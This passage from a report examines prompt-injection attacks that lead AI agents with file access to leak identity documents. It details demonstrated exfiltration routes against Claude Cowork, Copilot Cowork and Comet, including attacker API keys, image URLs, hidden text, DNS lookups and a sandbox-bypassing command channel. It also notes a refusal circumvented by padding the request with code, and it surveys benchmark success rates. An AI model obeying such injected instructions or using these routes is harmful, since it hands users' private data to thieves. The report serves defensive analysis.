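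Some Mac writers suspected that privacy wasn't Apple's only motive. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, has some sympathy for the argument that the warnings help Apple by discouraging the use of rival agents, since Siri has comparable access without the same prompts. Viticci still prefers the new system and thinks it could lead more people to install agents, because those who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with a whole disk might trust them with one folder. If so, people would give agents access to less on average, but more people would have an exposed folder.

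### Agents in Windows 11

Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* described a preview, introduced in late 2025, in which an agent ran under its own Windows account instead of the user's. The feature was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and it then applied to everyone who used the computer. Agents could then request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos. Microsoft warned on the same page that prompt injection could lead to data theft.

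A separate account partly solves Hardy's problem, because the agent no longer has all of its user's authority. The browser's stored data and most programs' private files are outside the six folders. But people tend to save identity papers in Documents, Downloads and Desktop, and Pictures may well contain a phone photo of a driving licence. The rules also apply only to agents that use the feature. A program such as OpenClaw, installed in the ordinary way, starts with the rights of the user who runs it.

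### What an ordinary computer holds

A tax return is probably the most useful single document to an identity thief. It typically contains a full name, an address, a government identification number and an income, and it may list the same details for a spouse or children. A US return also contains the adjusted gross income that the IRS uses to verify the filer's identity when they file electronically the following year.

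A passport scan gives a thief a photograph, a document number and a date of birth. Some companies accept an uploaded image as proof of identity, though a scan alone won't pass a check that also requires live video of the applicant's face. A scan made for a landlord or employer may stay in the Downloads folder long after the application is over.

Bank statements show account numbers and recent payments, which can help a thief answer a bank's security questions over the phone. They also serve as proof of address. Payslips name the employer and show the salary, so a thief could use one to support a loan application. In some countries, payslips also include a government identification number.

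The risk from saved passwords depends on how they are stored. Anyone who reads a spreadsheet of passwords can log in to any listed account that doesn't require a second login step. A password manager encrypts its contents, so a copy of its file is of little use without the master password or key.

A stolen session cookie can be worse than a stolen password. When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data, the cookie, in the browser and accepts it on later visits as proof of the login. A thief who copies a working cookie may get into the account without the password or the code sent to the owner's phone, until the cookie expires or the site detects suspicious activity. Some browsers encrypt their cookies, in which case the agent would also need the key.

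Operating systems protect this kind of data unevenly. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a finding that macOS 27 blocks Terminal from opening Firefox's data folder but lets it open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. Apple keeps a list of the apps whose folders get this protection, and MacPass wasn't on it.

An agent is also good at finding these documents. A simple search for the word "passport" would miss a scan whose filename is a number, but an agent whose model can read images could open the scan and recognise it.

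### One household computer under four grants

Suppose a couple share a Mac but have separate accounts. One of them asks an agent to sort the folder of household papers in Documents. A PDF in that folder, supposedly from a letting agency, contains an instruction to collect identity papers, and the agent follows it. The table shows what the agent could open under each grant, assuming it has only that grant and the cloud drive doesn't keep copies on the Mac.

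| Item and location | Household folder only | Desktop, Documents and Downloads | Full Disk Access | Whole cloud drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility bills and bank statements, in the household folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tax returns and payslips, elsewhere in Documents | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passport scan, in Downloads | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spreadsheet of passwords, on the Desktop | No | Yes | Yes | No |
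| Old emails with attachments, in the mail database | No | No | Yes | No |
| Session cookies, in Safari's data | No | No | Yes | No |
| Partner's private files, in the other account | No | No | No | No |
| A parent's bank and medical papers, in a shared cloud folder | No | No | No | Yes |

Even the smallest grant of file access exposes the bank statements, because the malicious PDF is in the same folder. The couple could move the statements elsewhere, but then the agent couldn't sort them.

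Exposure increases most when the agent's access expands from the single folder to the three standard ones. The agent can then read the tax returns, the passport scan and the passwords, which together give a thief most of what they would need to impersonate the user. Full Disk Access adds the cookies and years of correspondence, including any identity documents attached to old emails.

The cloud drive exposes a parent who never chose to use an agent. The parent shared some papers with an adult child so that the child could help with the bank, and the agent gained access to those papers because the child had connected the drive to it.

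## How files leave the computer: three demonstrations

When an AI agent opens a passport scan, the scan's contents go into the model's context window, which the attacker can't see. Exfiltration, the transfer of a user's data to an attacker, also requires a way to send the data somewhere the attacker can read it, such as a web server or account the attacker controls.

Companies that make agents try to block such routes. Many run the agent's code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses the code can reach. The sandbox may block every address except those on an approved list, called an allowlist. But agents need network access for most jobs, so some routes have to stay open. In the best-known demonstrations, the stolen files left by a route that the product permitted.

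### Permitted routes

A file can leave through a trusted web service if strangers can also have accounts on it. If a cloud drive is on the allowlist, for example, the sandbox lets an upload through without checking whose account will receive the file.

Visiting a web page can also send data out, because the server logs the page's address, which can contain stolen text. Ordinary sites also put data in addresses, such as the dates and destination a visitor types into a travel search.

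Pictures in emails and chat messages can leak data in the same way. The message often holds only the picture's address, and the reader's app fetches the picture when the reader opens the message. An agent that writes the message can put stolen data in that address. The app then sends out the data when it requests the picture, even if the agent's sandbox has no internet access.

Some messaging apps automatically fetch linked pages to show a preview. The security company PromptArmor warns in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that a malicious link in an agent's message can therefore leak data as soon as it arrives, whereas without previews the user would typically have to click it. OpenClaw used through Telegram was exposed to this by default.

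An agent could also email the files to the attacker. This is the route users are most likely to think of, and products often require the user's approval before an agent sends anything.

### Claude Cowork

The flaw behind the first demonstration was older than Cowork. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined which addresses Claude's chat assistant could contact when it ran code. By default, it could contact a short list of addresses, which Anthropic described as sites for downloading software packages. The first address on the list was for Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude.

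That service also stores files. Anyone with an Anthropic developer account can upload files of up to 30 megabytes, and each file goes to the account whose key is sent with the request. Rehberger realised that an instruction in a document could supply the attacker's key. Claude would then upload the user's data to Anthropic, as the sandbox allowed, but into the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* gives an example in which a user asks Claude to summarise a document, and Claude sends the attacker a copy of the user's most recent conversation with it.

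The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because an account key in the middle of a document looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually got it working again by surrounding the request with harmless code.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on October 25. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, saying it was a model safety issue and outside the scope of its programme for security flaws. Five days later it confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it should not have closed this one. The route was still open when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026.

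PromptArmor published its demonstration, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, two days after the release. Its test user connected Cowork to a folder of property papers, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user then uploaded a Word document of the kind people share on online forums. It looked like a skill file that somebody had edited in Word and saved in the wrong format. Skill files are normally plain text, which can't hide a sentence through formatting, but the Word format let PromptArmor hide its instruction in white one-point type on a white page, with almost no line spacing.

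The user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with this skill. Claude opened the document and read the hidden text along with the rest. It followed the hidden text and ran a command that used the attacker's key to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's service. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. The file appeared in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

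That file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. The attack targeted it because it was the largest, which is a crude way to find identity papers, since the largest file in a folder of household papers might be a passport scan or an appliance manual. But the same upload method would have worked for any file in the folder, and Rehberger had pointed out that an attacker could upload several.

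The sandbox limited the damage. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Cowork originally ran the agent in a virtual machine that could access only the workspace the user had selected. The attack stayed within that limit and stole a paper that the user had deliberately shared with the agent.

PromptArmor ran this attack against Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model. In a separate test, Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest, uploaded customer records by the same route after a user building an AI tool gave it a software integration guide containing the attacker's instruction. Choosing the stronger model therefore didn't remove the risk. The tests can't show how much harder Opus was to fool, because they used different tasks and files, and PromptArmor gave no success rate for either.

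Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) recounts that when Cowork launched, Anthropic advised users not to give it access to sensitive files and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops. It agreed with Willison that it isn't fair to ask people who don't program to spot such actions. In this case, Cowork displayed a line saying that it was running a command, and the user would have had to expand that line and understand the command to see where the file was going.

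Anthropic then promised to change how Cowork's virtual machine dealt with the upload service, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026). In May 2026, Anthropic described the finished fix in *How we contain Claude across products*. A proxy, a program that network traffic has to pass through, now checks requests from the virtual machine to Anthropic's service and allows only those with the key issued to that session. An upload with an attacker's key therefore fails. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. Rehberger had proposed much the same restriction in October.

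Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to treat the allowlist as a set of safe destinations, because permission to contact an address is permission to use everything available there. In this case, that included uploading files to any customer's account. Anthropic's description covers the version of Cowork that ran on the user's computer, before most sessions moved to the cloud, so it doesn't show how cloud sessions handle the same kind of request.

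### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork acts with the user's identity from inside a sandbox and runs largely on Anthropic's models, as PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) explains. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting a message in Teams.

In May 2026 PromptArmor reported an exception. The agent immediately sent any message addressed to the user, who had no setting to change this. Even a message to oneself can contain a picture from somebody else's server, and opening the message in Teams or Outlook makes the app request that picture.

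A whole document doesn't fit well in an image's web address, but a link to one fits easily. Copilot Cowork can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who obtains one can download the file from anywhere.

In the demonstration, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user has added a skill file found online. It has 81 lines, of which five contain the injected instruction, and those five are about as long as the rest. The attack then runs as follows:

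1. The user asks for a recap of the week's work, and the agent loads the skill.
2. The five lines describe a service that makes document previews for the recap. To use it, the agent creates a download link for each recent file.
3. The agent writes a Teams message to the user and puts the links in the addresses of its pictures. It posts the message without asking.
4. The user opens Teams. The app requests the pictures from the attacker's server, and the links arrive with the requests.
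5. The attacker follows the links and downloads the files, which include financial and personal information.

A user who checked the agent's activity log could still have missed this, because the log listed the Teams message but didn't show the malicious contents, even when the user clicked on the entry. The talk of previews also gave the agent an innocent reason for each step, much as the notes file in Gadgil and colleagues' tests made an outdated package look like part of the normal setup.

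The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and the wording of the user's request made no difference as long as the agent loaded the skill. Five trials are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since an attack that works only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty. But the results do rule out a lucky success from an attack that almost always fails.

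PromptArmor first used the automatic setting, which switches between Claude Opus 4.7 and the less capable Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7 directly, the same five lines worked and the agent leaked more files. Opus searched more thoroughly for recently edited documents, and found every document from the user's earlier Copilot Cowork sessions that week as well as the ones the automatic setting had found. A stronger model may be harder to hijack, but once hijacked, it can also carry out the attacker's task more thoroughly.

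People also schedule jobs like a weekly recap. The agent would then load the skill every week with nobody watching, and the user would leak a new set of links each time they opened the message.

PromptArmor published this as a risk in the product's design. Each part is harmless by itself, but combining them makes the theft possible. The report includes no reply from Microsoft, which doesn't appear to have announced a change to this route. An employer's administrators can stop the agent from creating the links by blocking downloads from particular sites. This is a major inconvenience for staff, who can then open files from those sites only in a browser and can't print them or use the ordinary Word and Excel apps.

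### Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. Like other browsers, it can display the files and folders on the user's computer when given the right kind of address. This is fairly safe in an ordinary browser, because only the user can enter such an address. Comet's agent could also open these addresses when a task seemed to require it.

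*PerplexedBrowser*, published in March 2026, shows how Zenity Labs stole a file through a calendar invitation. Zenity Labs is the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents. The invitation is for a job interview and includes believable names, a time and an agenda. Below these is a long run of blank lines, followed by text that few people would scroll down to find.

That text imitated a button for accepting the meeting and included a note that the normal button was broken. The note copied the format of Comet's internal reminders to its model. Zenity had discovered this format by extracting Comet's standing instructions. The fake button resembles the one that Choi and colleagues used against Claude in Chrome, and the copied format probably exploited the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

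When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent went to Zenity's website instead. The instructions there were in Hebrew because Zenity had found that changing the language helped get past Comet's protections. They described the task as a treasure hunt and did not mention passwords directly. A button on the site led to the folders on the user's computer, where the agent found and opened a particular file containing made-up login details. The agent then followed an instruction to turn what it had read into a "code" and visit a web address containing that code, which sent the details to Zenity's server.

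Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack because the user does nothing after asking Comet to accept the meeting. The attack still requires that request, but it is an ordinary one. In one run, Comet showed a warning after it had sent the data. In another, which ran entirely in the background, it showed no warning.

The route suits some kinds of identity theft better than others, because a web address can easily hold a password or an account number but is an awkward way to move a scanned passport.

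Zenity reported the attack on October 22, 2025. Perplexity reproduced it, classified it as critical and, on January 23, 2026, issued a patch that stopped the agent from opening addresses for local files. Four days later Zenity told Perplexity that a variation on those addresses still worked. Perplexity issued a second patch on February 11. Two days later, 114 days after the first report, Zenity confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

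The block is in the browser's code, so it applies regardless of the model's output. Users can still open their own files by entering an address. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation. Zenity considers this useful but weaker than the block, because it still depends on the model.

The fix removed the agent's access to local files. The agent can still send data out, because a browser has to be able to visit outside pages. The fix also doesn't protect documents in the user's email or cloud drive, which Comet can read if the user has logged in there.

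### How the three attacks compare

| | Claude Cowork | Copilot Cowork | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier file | Word document posing as a skill file | Skill file with five injected lines | Calendar invitation that led to the attacker's website |
| Files within reach | The folder the user had connected | Files the user could open in Microsoft 365 | Files on the computer that the browser could open |
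| Outbound route | Upload to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service | Download links in the addresses of pictures | Stolen text in the address of a visited page |
| What the user had to do | Upload the document and ask for an analysis that used it | Add the skill, ask for a recap and open the message | Ask Comet to accept the meeting |
| Status in early December 2026 | Fixed, according to Anthropic | No announced fix | Fixed, as Zenity confirmed |

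The carrier files reach victims in different ways. Someone has to find a malicious skill file and choose to install it. The Comet attack began with a calendar invitation, which anyone can send to a stranger, so it had the most useful starting point for a thief who wants many victims. Zenity notes that other content the agent reads could have worked equally well.

A single successful run proves that a product allowed the theft on the day of the test. Two of the three companies have also confirmed the attacks on their products. Anthropic gives its own account of the same sequence in Cowork, and Perplexity reproduced Zenity's attack before patching it. Microsoft has not confirmed the Copilot Cowork demonstration, although PromptArmor published the steps in enough detail that Microsoft could dispute them.

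The demonstrations are much weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed against ordinary users. PromptArmor and Zenity both sell services that address these risks. They chose the file that carried the attack, the files to steal, the user's request and the product's settings, and they had no reason to publish a combination that failed. Zenity set up one Google account as the attacker and another as the victim, then rewrote the invitation until the attack worked across a wide range of requests. A criminal could practise the same way, so the method is realistic, but a high success rate for the final invitation doesn't count the earlier versions that failed.

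Anthropic reports attack success rates for Opus 4.7 that are far below five out of five. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them.

The type of carrier file probably explains much of the gap, since an agent is supposed to follow a skill file. Malicious text from a trusted source also misdirected Claude in an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting instructions into Claude Code. The instructions included routine setup steps and a step to read the employee's login details for a cloud service and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's filters check for actions that don't match what the user wants, and here the user appeared to be asking for the theft.

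The researchers ran all three attacks on their own accounts, using files they had prepared, so the attacks are not evidence that criminals have stolen anyone's documents this way.

### Unintended routes

Two other attacks from 2026 used routes that the sandbox's designers hadn't meant to leave open. One was in the environment where ChatGPT runs code to analyse a user's files. OpenAI had blocked ordinary web traffic from it, but domain name lookups still worked, as The Jerusalem Post explained. These lookups turn a website's name into a numerical address. The query can reach a server run by the name's owner, so an attacker who owns a name can receive data by getting a computer to look up that name with the data added to it.

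Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that one malicious prompt could use this route to leak a user's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI told the researchers it had already found the underlying problem itself. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports that OpenAI fully deployed a fix on February 20, more than a month before Check Point published.

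The other attack came after all three main demonstrations and gave the attacker a two-way connection. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* again begins with a skill file that a user found online. Skills in Copilot Cowork can include scripts, small programs that the agent runs. When the user asked the agent to check a contract against a proposal, one of the skill's scripts produced a genuine report on the inconsistencies and also started the attack.

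The sandbox prevented the script from contacting the internet directly. But Copilot Cowork used a separate service, outside the sandbox, to copy files in and out, and that service accepted a web address as the source of a file. When the script gave it an address on the attacker's server, the service fetched a file of commands and placed it in the sandbox, where the script ran them. The script returned the results by having the service fetch another address that contained them. The script checked for new commands every couple of seconds.

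In the earlier attacks, the thief had to decide in advance what to take and describe it in the carrier file or on a web page. A two-way connection lets the thief see what is available before choosing. PromptArmor listed the victim's Outlook messages and then retrieved a full email thread about a business deal. An identity thief could look for a mortgage application the same way, and then for any papers mentioned in it.

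Pressing the stop button didn't help, because the script kept running in the background after the agent stopped. A model that was good at resisting injected instructions wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because once the agent started the script, the script could read the user's mail and files through the agent's tools without any further decisions by the model.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, 2026. Microsoft asked for more information a month later and confirmed on August 19 that it had mitigated the problem.

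## How often attacks succeed in tests

To measure how often attacks work, researchers run an agent on many prepared attacks and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share in which the agent completes the attacker's goal. In tests from 2026, this rate ranges from 0% to 100%, and one study found both extremes with the same model. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test, especially what carried the instruction and what the researchers counted as a success.

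### Installation guides that ask for private files

Software projects usually come with a README, a text file that describes the project and how to install it. Many programmers now ask an agent to follow the README and install the project. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) added instructions to these files for the agent to send private data from the user's disk to an outside server.

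The researchers' benchmark, ReadSecBench, contains 500 real READMEs from the code-sharing site GitHub, divided evenly among five programming languages. The main tests used Claude Computer Use, a commercial agent that could open files, run commands and contact the internet. It ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an old model by 2026. Each measurement was the average of three runs, each using a new random sample of 200 files. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the server, so uploading the wrong file was a failure. The most effective attacks succeeded 85% of the time.

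The researchers varied the wording, the location and the method of sending. With this model, a plain command worked better than a polite suggestion, a request on behalf of the team or an appeal to company policy. The agent's logs showed that it tended to treat suggestions as optional and skip them.

The attack also worked when the instruction was on a page linked from the README, or several links further on, where someone who checked only the README would miss it. In a small test with seven trials of each version, the agent uploaded the file through an online document service six times when the instruction was in the README, seven times when it was one or two links away, and three times when it was four or five links away.

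Whether the agent complied depended most on how it was told to send the file. It copied the file to a server with a system command about as often as it uploaded it through an app. But when told to email the file, it complied in only one or two of seven trials, however many links away the instruction was. Kao and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to treat email as risky without recognising the same risk in other routes.

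An instruction still worked when it made up only a small part of a long README, and its position in the file hardly mattered. The researchers therefore wanted to know whether a person would notice it.

The researchers recruited 15 people at a European university, aged 23 to 30, who had all used READMEs before. Most had studied computing or engineering. The researchers gave each person three READMEs and asked them to identify sentences that should be clarified, revised or removed to make the file clearer or more complete. The instructions did not mention security, because the researchers wanted to measure what people notice during ordinary reading.

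None of the reviewers identified the injected instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews, they reported nothing abnormal, and in 18 they objected only to grammar or awkward phrasing. In the other three, they expressed a vague feeling that something was inappropriate or dangerous but didn't point to the instruction.

This is reasonable evidence that people miss such instructions when reading for another purpose. It doesn't show how well they would do if warned to look for an attack, which the researchers leave to future work. The group was also small. Even if one person in six would notice the instructions, there would be about a 6% chance that nobody in a group of 15 did. Users of a personal agent may do worse than these reviewers, since they often don't read the file at all.

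### A real OpenClaw installation

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested an agent more like one a household might use. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to working test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They also created a folder of documents for an invented person, including a monthly budget, travel plans and a bank statement in Downloads.

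The attacks had five possible goals. Two were to steal information, either by finding cryptocurrency wallet files and emailing the findings to an outsider or by sending an outsider a summary of the user's recent email. The other three were to turn off the computer's firewall, run the attacker's script, and transfer cryptocurrency. The researchers combined these goals with different phrasings and delivery channels to make 169 cases, and ran them on five models. An attack counted as successful if the injected text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the goal. Another model judged the transcripts, and the researchers checked sent emails, transactions and security settings where they could.

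| Where the attacker put the instruction | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Software package | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
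| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The local document, a to-do list, is the closest match to a file in a household folder, and it produced the widest spread between models. The user asked the agent to complete the items in order, so the agent had permission to follow the list and had to notice that one item didn't belong. Attack rates might have been lower if the user had asked for a summary instead. But permission to follow the file can't fully explain the results, because the user also asked the agent to follow the steps in the web tutorial, where four of the five models never carried out the attack.

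The group chat attacks worked on every model because OpenClaw gave messages from anyone in the chat the same label as the user's own messages, whereas it labelled files and emails as tool output. The attacker only had to mention the agent and state a request. This also worked under OpenClaw's default group setting. A parent who added such an agent to a school group chat would have let every other member give it orders, at least in the March 2026 version that the researchers tested.

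Without these 15 cases, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 falls from 10.7% to 1.9%, and the rate for GPT-5.3-Codex falls from 27.2% to 20.1%. The overall rates are averages over a mix of channels that the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often attacks would succeed against a typical user's agent.

Zhao and colleagues report their results by channel, not by goal, so the study has no overall rate for data theft, but its design allows a range to be worked out. Of the 169 cases, 68 were attempts to steal information. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the local document, including 20 attempted thefts, but all five models carried out all six thefts attempted through group chat. Across all channels, Opus 4.6 must have completed between six and nine of the 68 thefts, or 9–13%. The same reasoning gives a range of 12% to 51% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is too wide to be much use.

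The researchers picked their ten reusable phrasings from a catalogue of 77 after trial runs, so the results don't measure how often a typical criminal's attempt would succeed. They also didn't report repeated runs, although a model can respond differently to the same input each time.

### Documents that change the task

An injected instruction can do harm without stealing anything. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes many such cases in a benchmark of 406 tasks for OpenClaw and two related agents. In 100 of these tasks, an honest user asks the agent to work with a document that contains an attacker's instruction. One document, for example, recommends rejecting a proposal, but its footer tells the agent to report that the document recommends acceptance. In another, a note leads the agent to send a reply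 that the user only wanted it to draft.

On OpenClaw, these attacks succeeded 17% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 58–67% of the time against two GPT and two Gemini models. These rates cover 100 tasks, only 20 of which involved stealing credentials. In those 20, an email contained what looked like a standard procedure, which told the agent to put a password and an access key in its reply. The rates also count attacks that led to wrong answers, unwanted emails and deleted files.

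Another 146 tasks tested whether the agent put credentials somewhere they shouldn't be, such as an outgoing message or an unprotected log. The leak rate on OpenClaw ranged from 8.2% with Opus 4.6 to 67.8% with GPT-5.4. Many of these tasks contained no injected instruction. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise a project's settings in a shared document, and the agent would copy the passwords too. The rates therefore reflect careless handling of secrets as much as weak resistance to attack, though a thief could benefit from either.

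Niu and colleagues also tested malicious skills. On OpenClaw with Opus 4.6, 54 of the 100 skill attacks succeeded. Twenty of the 100 used a bundled program that ran without involving the model, and all of these worked. Of the other 80, 34 (43%) succeeded, compared with 17% of attacks that put instructions in documents. The attacks had different goals, so the type of file may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is consistent with the demonstrations against Cowork and Copilot Cowork, in which a skill file succeeded against models that resist most attacks in ordinary content.

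An attack's success rate also depends on the program that runs the model. SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra security features, reduced the success rate of document attacks on GPT-5.4 from 61% to 26%, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro the rate rose from 58% to 71%. The researchers say the rate rose because SeClaw required the model to fill in fixed fields when it sent a notification, and Gemini put real passwords in them. That may explain some of the rise, but most of the document tasks didn't involve passwords. A success rate measured with one model and agent may not hold when either one changes.

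### What the developers measure

AI companies test their models for prompt injection before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. These tests often use an adaptive attacker, who revises an attack after seeing it fail.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, the attack success rate was 0.41% in coding tests with an adaptive attacker and 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). These tests come closest to the work of an agent that runs commands and edits files, but they don't cover tasks such as sorting scanned household papers.

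The same system card covers Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use tests, it ranked between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

Zhao and colleagues identify the external benchmark in that card as Agent Red Teaming, which grew out of a public competition with 1.8 million submissions. In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants in this competition, which the organisers described in 2025, attacked several leading agents in realistic settings. Some tried to obtain confidential information or make unauthorised payments, and others tried to get the agent to produce forbidden content such as malicious code. The benchmark's attacks are unusually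 varied because the competition was so large, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of file theft. Gray Swan keeps most of the tests private, partly so that developers can't tune their models to them.

In OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Personal agents are exposed to the second kind, so a single success rate covering both could make them look safer than they are.

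### Why the rates differ

Several groups tested Claude Opus 4.6, and comparing their results makes it easier to see what besides the model affects how often attacks succeed. The last two rows in the table come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as VentureBeat reported them. In the final row, the agent used a computer through its graphical interface, looking at the screen and clicking as a person would.

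| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| To-do list in OpenClaw (Zhao and colleagues) | 0% of 50 cases |
| Group chat in OpenClaw (Zhao and colleagues) | 100% of 15 cases |
| Documents in OpenClaw (Niu and colleagues) | 17% of 100 tasks |
| Coding environment (VentureBeat) | 0% across 200 attempts |
| Graphical interface, without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |

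The model was equally capable in every row, so a buyer who looked only at the coding result would be badly misled about its safety when using a screen and a mouse. Anthropic's extra safeguards helped with the graphical interface, but the attacker still succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt.

With the same files, requests and agent, attacks using Zhao and colleagues' to-do list succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. Newer models also tend to resist attacks better, which is one reason not to treat the 85% from ReadSecBench as a current rate.

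Researchers can compare models by testing them all on the same attacks, written in advance. But these attacks can make a model look safer than it is. A model that has learned to recognise their phrasing will score well, even though a small change might defeat it. Testing with an adaptive attacker, who looks for such changes, is harder on the model but less uniform, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and how long they keep trying.

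Results also differ because tests define success differently. Kao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the stolen data arrived. In a separate simulation with four older models, they counted any call to a function that would have leaked data, and the rates were 46–79%. Another agent they tried, OpenDevin, found the right file and wrote the correct command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection. That attack would count as a success only under the looser definition. The stricter definition is better for estimating harm in one particular setup, while the looser one shows what might happen if the same model ran in an agent with a more permissive sandbox.

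A test can also give an attack several chances and count any success. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran each of 300 tasks three times and counted an attack as successful if the agent did something harmful in at least one run. By this measure, attacks on Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 73.0% of tasks. If every run had the same independent chance of harm, that chance would be about 35%. Most of the tasks were innocent requests that led to harm, such as forwarding a document that turned out to contain passwords, rather than prompt injections.

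In the same study, the rate rose to 92.7% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked as part of a team of agents. A coordinating agent divided each job into steps, and the agent carrying out a step often couldn't detect what made the whole job dangerous. Personal agents that hand work to sub-agents could have a similar weakness, although the study didn't test them.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, it has a probability 1 − p of failing. When attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

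1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With a success rate of 0.2%, it is about 10%. An attacker can cancel this tenfold improvement in resistance by making about ten times as many attempts. For a better than even chance, the attacker needs 35 attempts at 2% and 347 at 0.2%. Sending a few hundred emails costs very little, though a mail provider might block them.

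The formula also shows why it matters whether a published success rate is per attempt or per scenario. Fable 5's 0.41% came from a test with 200 attempts per scenario, and the figure could be either. If each attempt had a 0.41% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios. If 0.41% were the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, the model would be far safer.

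Opus 4.6's perfect result on the to-do list is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out an attack success rate of 2%. An attack with that rate would still fail 50 times in a row about 36% of the time.

Real attempts, however, are often not independent. Suppose that 2% of malicious files fool a model every time and the rest never do. Sending the same file 50 times would then succeed 2% of the time, not 64%, because the later copies add nothing. An attacker would have to send different files to improve the odds.

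Differences between targets have a similar effect. If half of all agents can never be fooled and the other half fall for 4% of attempts, the average success rate is 2%. But the chance that at least one of 50 attempts on a randomly chosen agent succeeds is about 43%, because repeated attempts don't help against the resistant half.

Something like this probably happened in the graphical interface test of Opus 4.6. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The measured rate was 78.6%, about what eight independent attempts would produce. Some scenarios were presumably easy to attack and others very hard, so most of the later attempts were made in scenarios where many had already failed.

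An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. A thief who emails a file to a stranger usually learns nothing from a failed attack, because it sends nothing back. But the thief can practise on their own copy of the same agent until an attack works. An earlier attack on the same agent can also make the next one easier, as Gadgil and colleagues found with Haiku 4.5.

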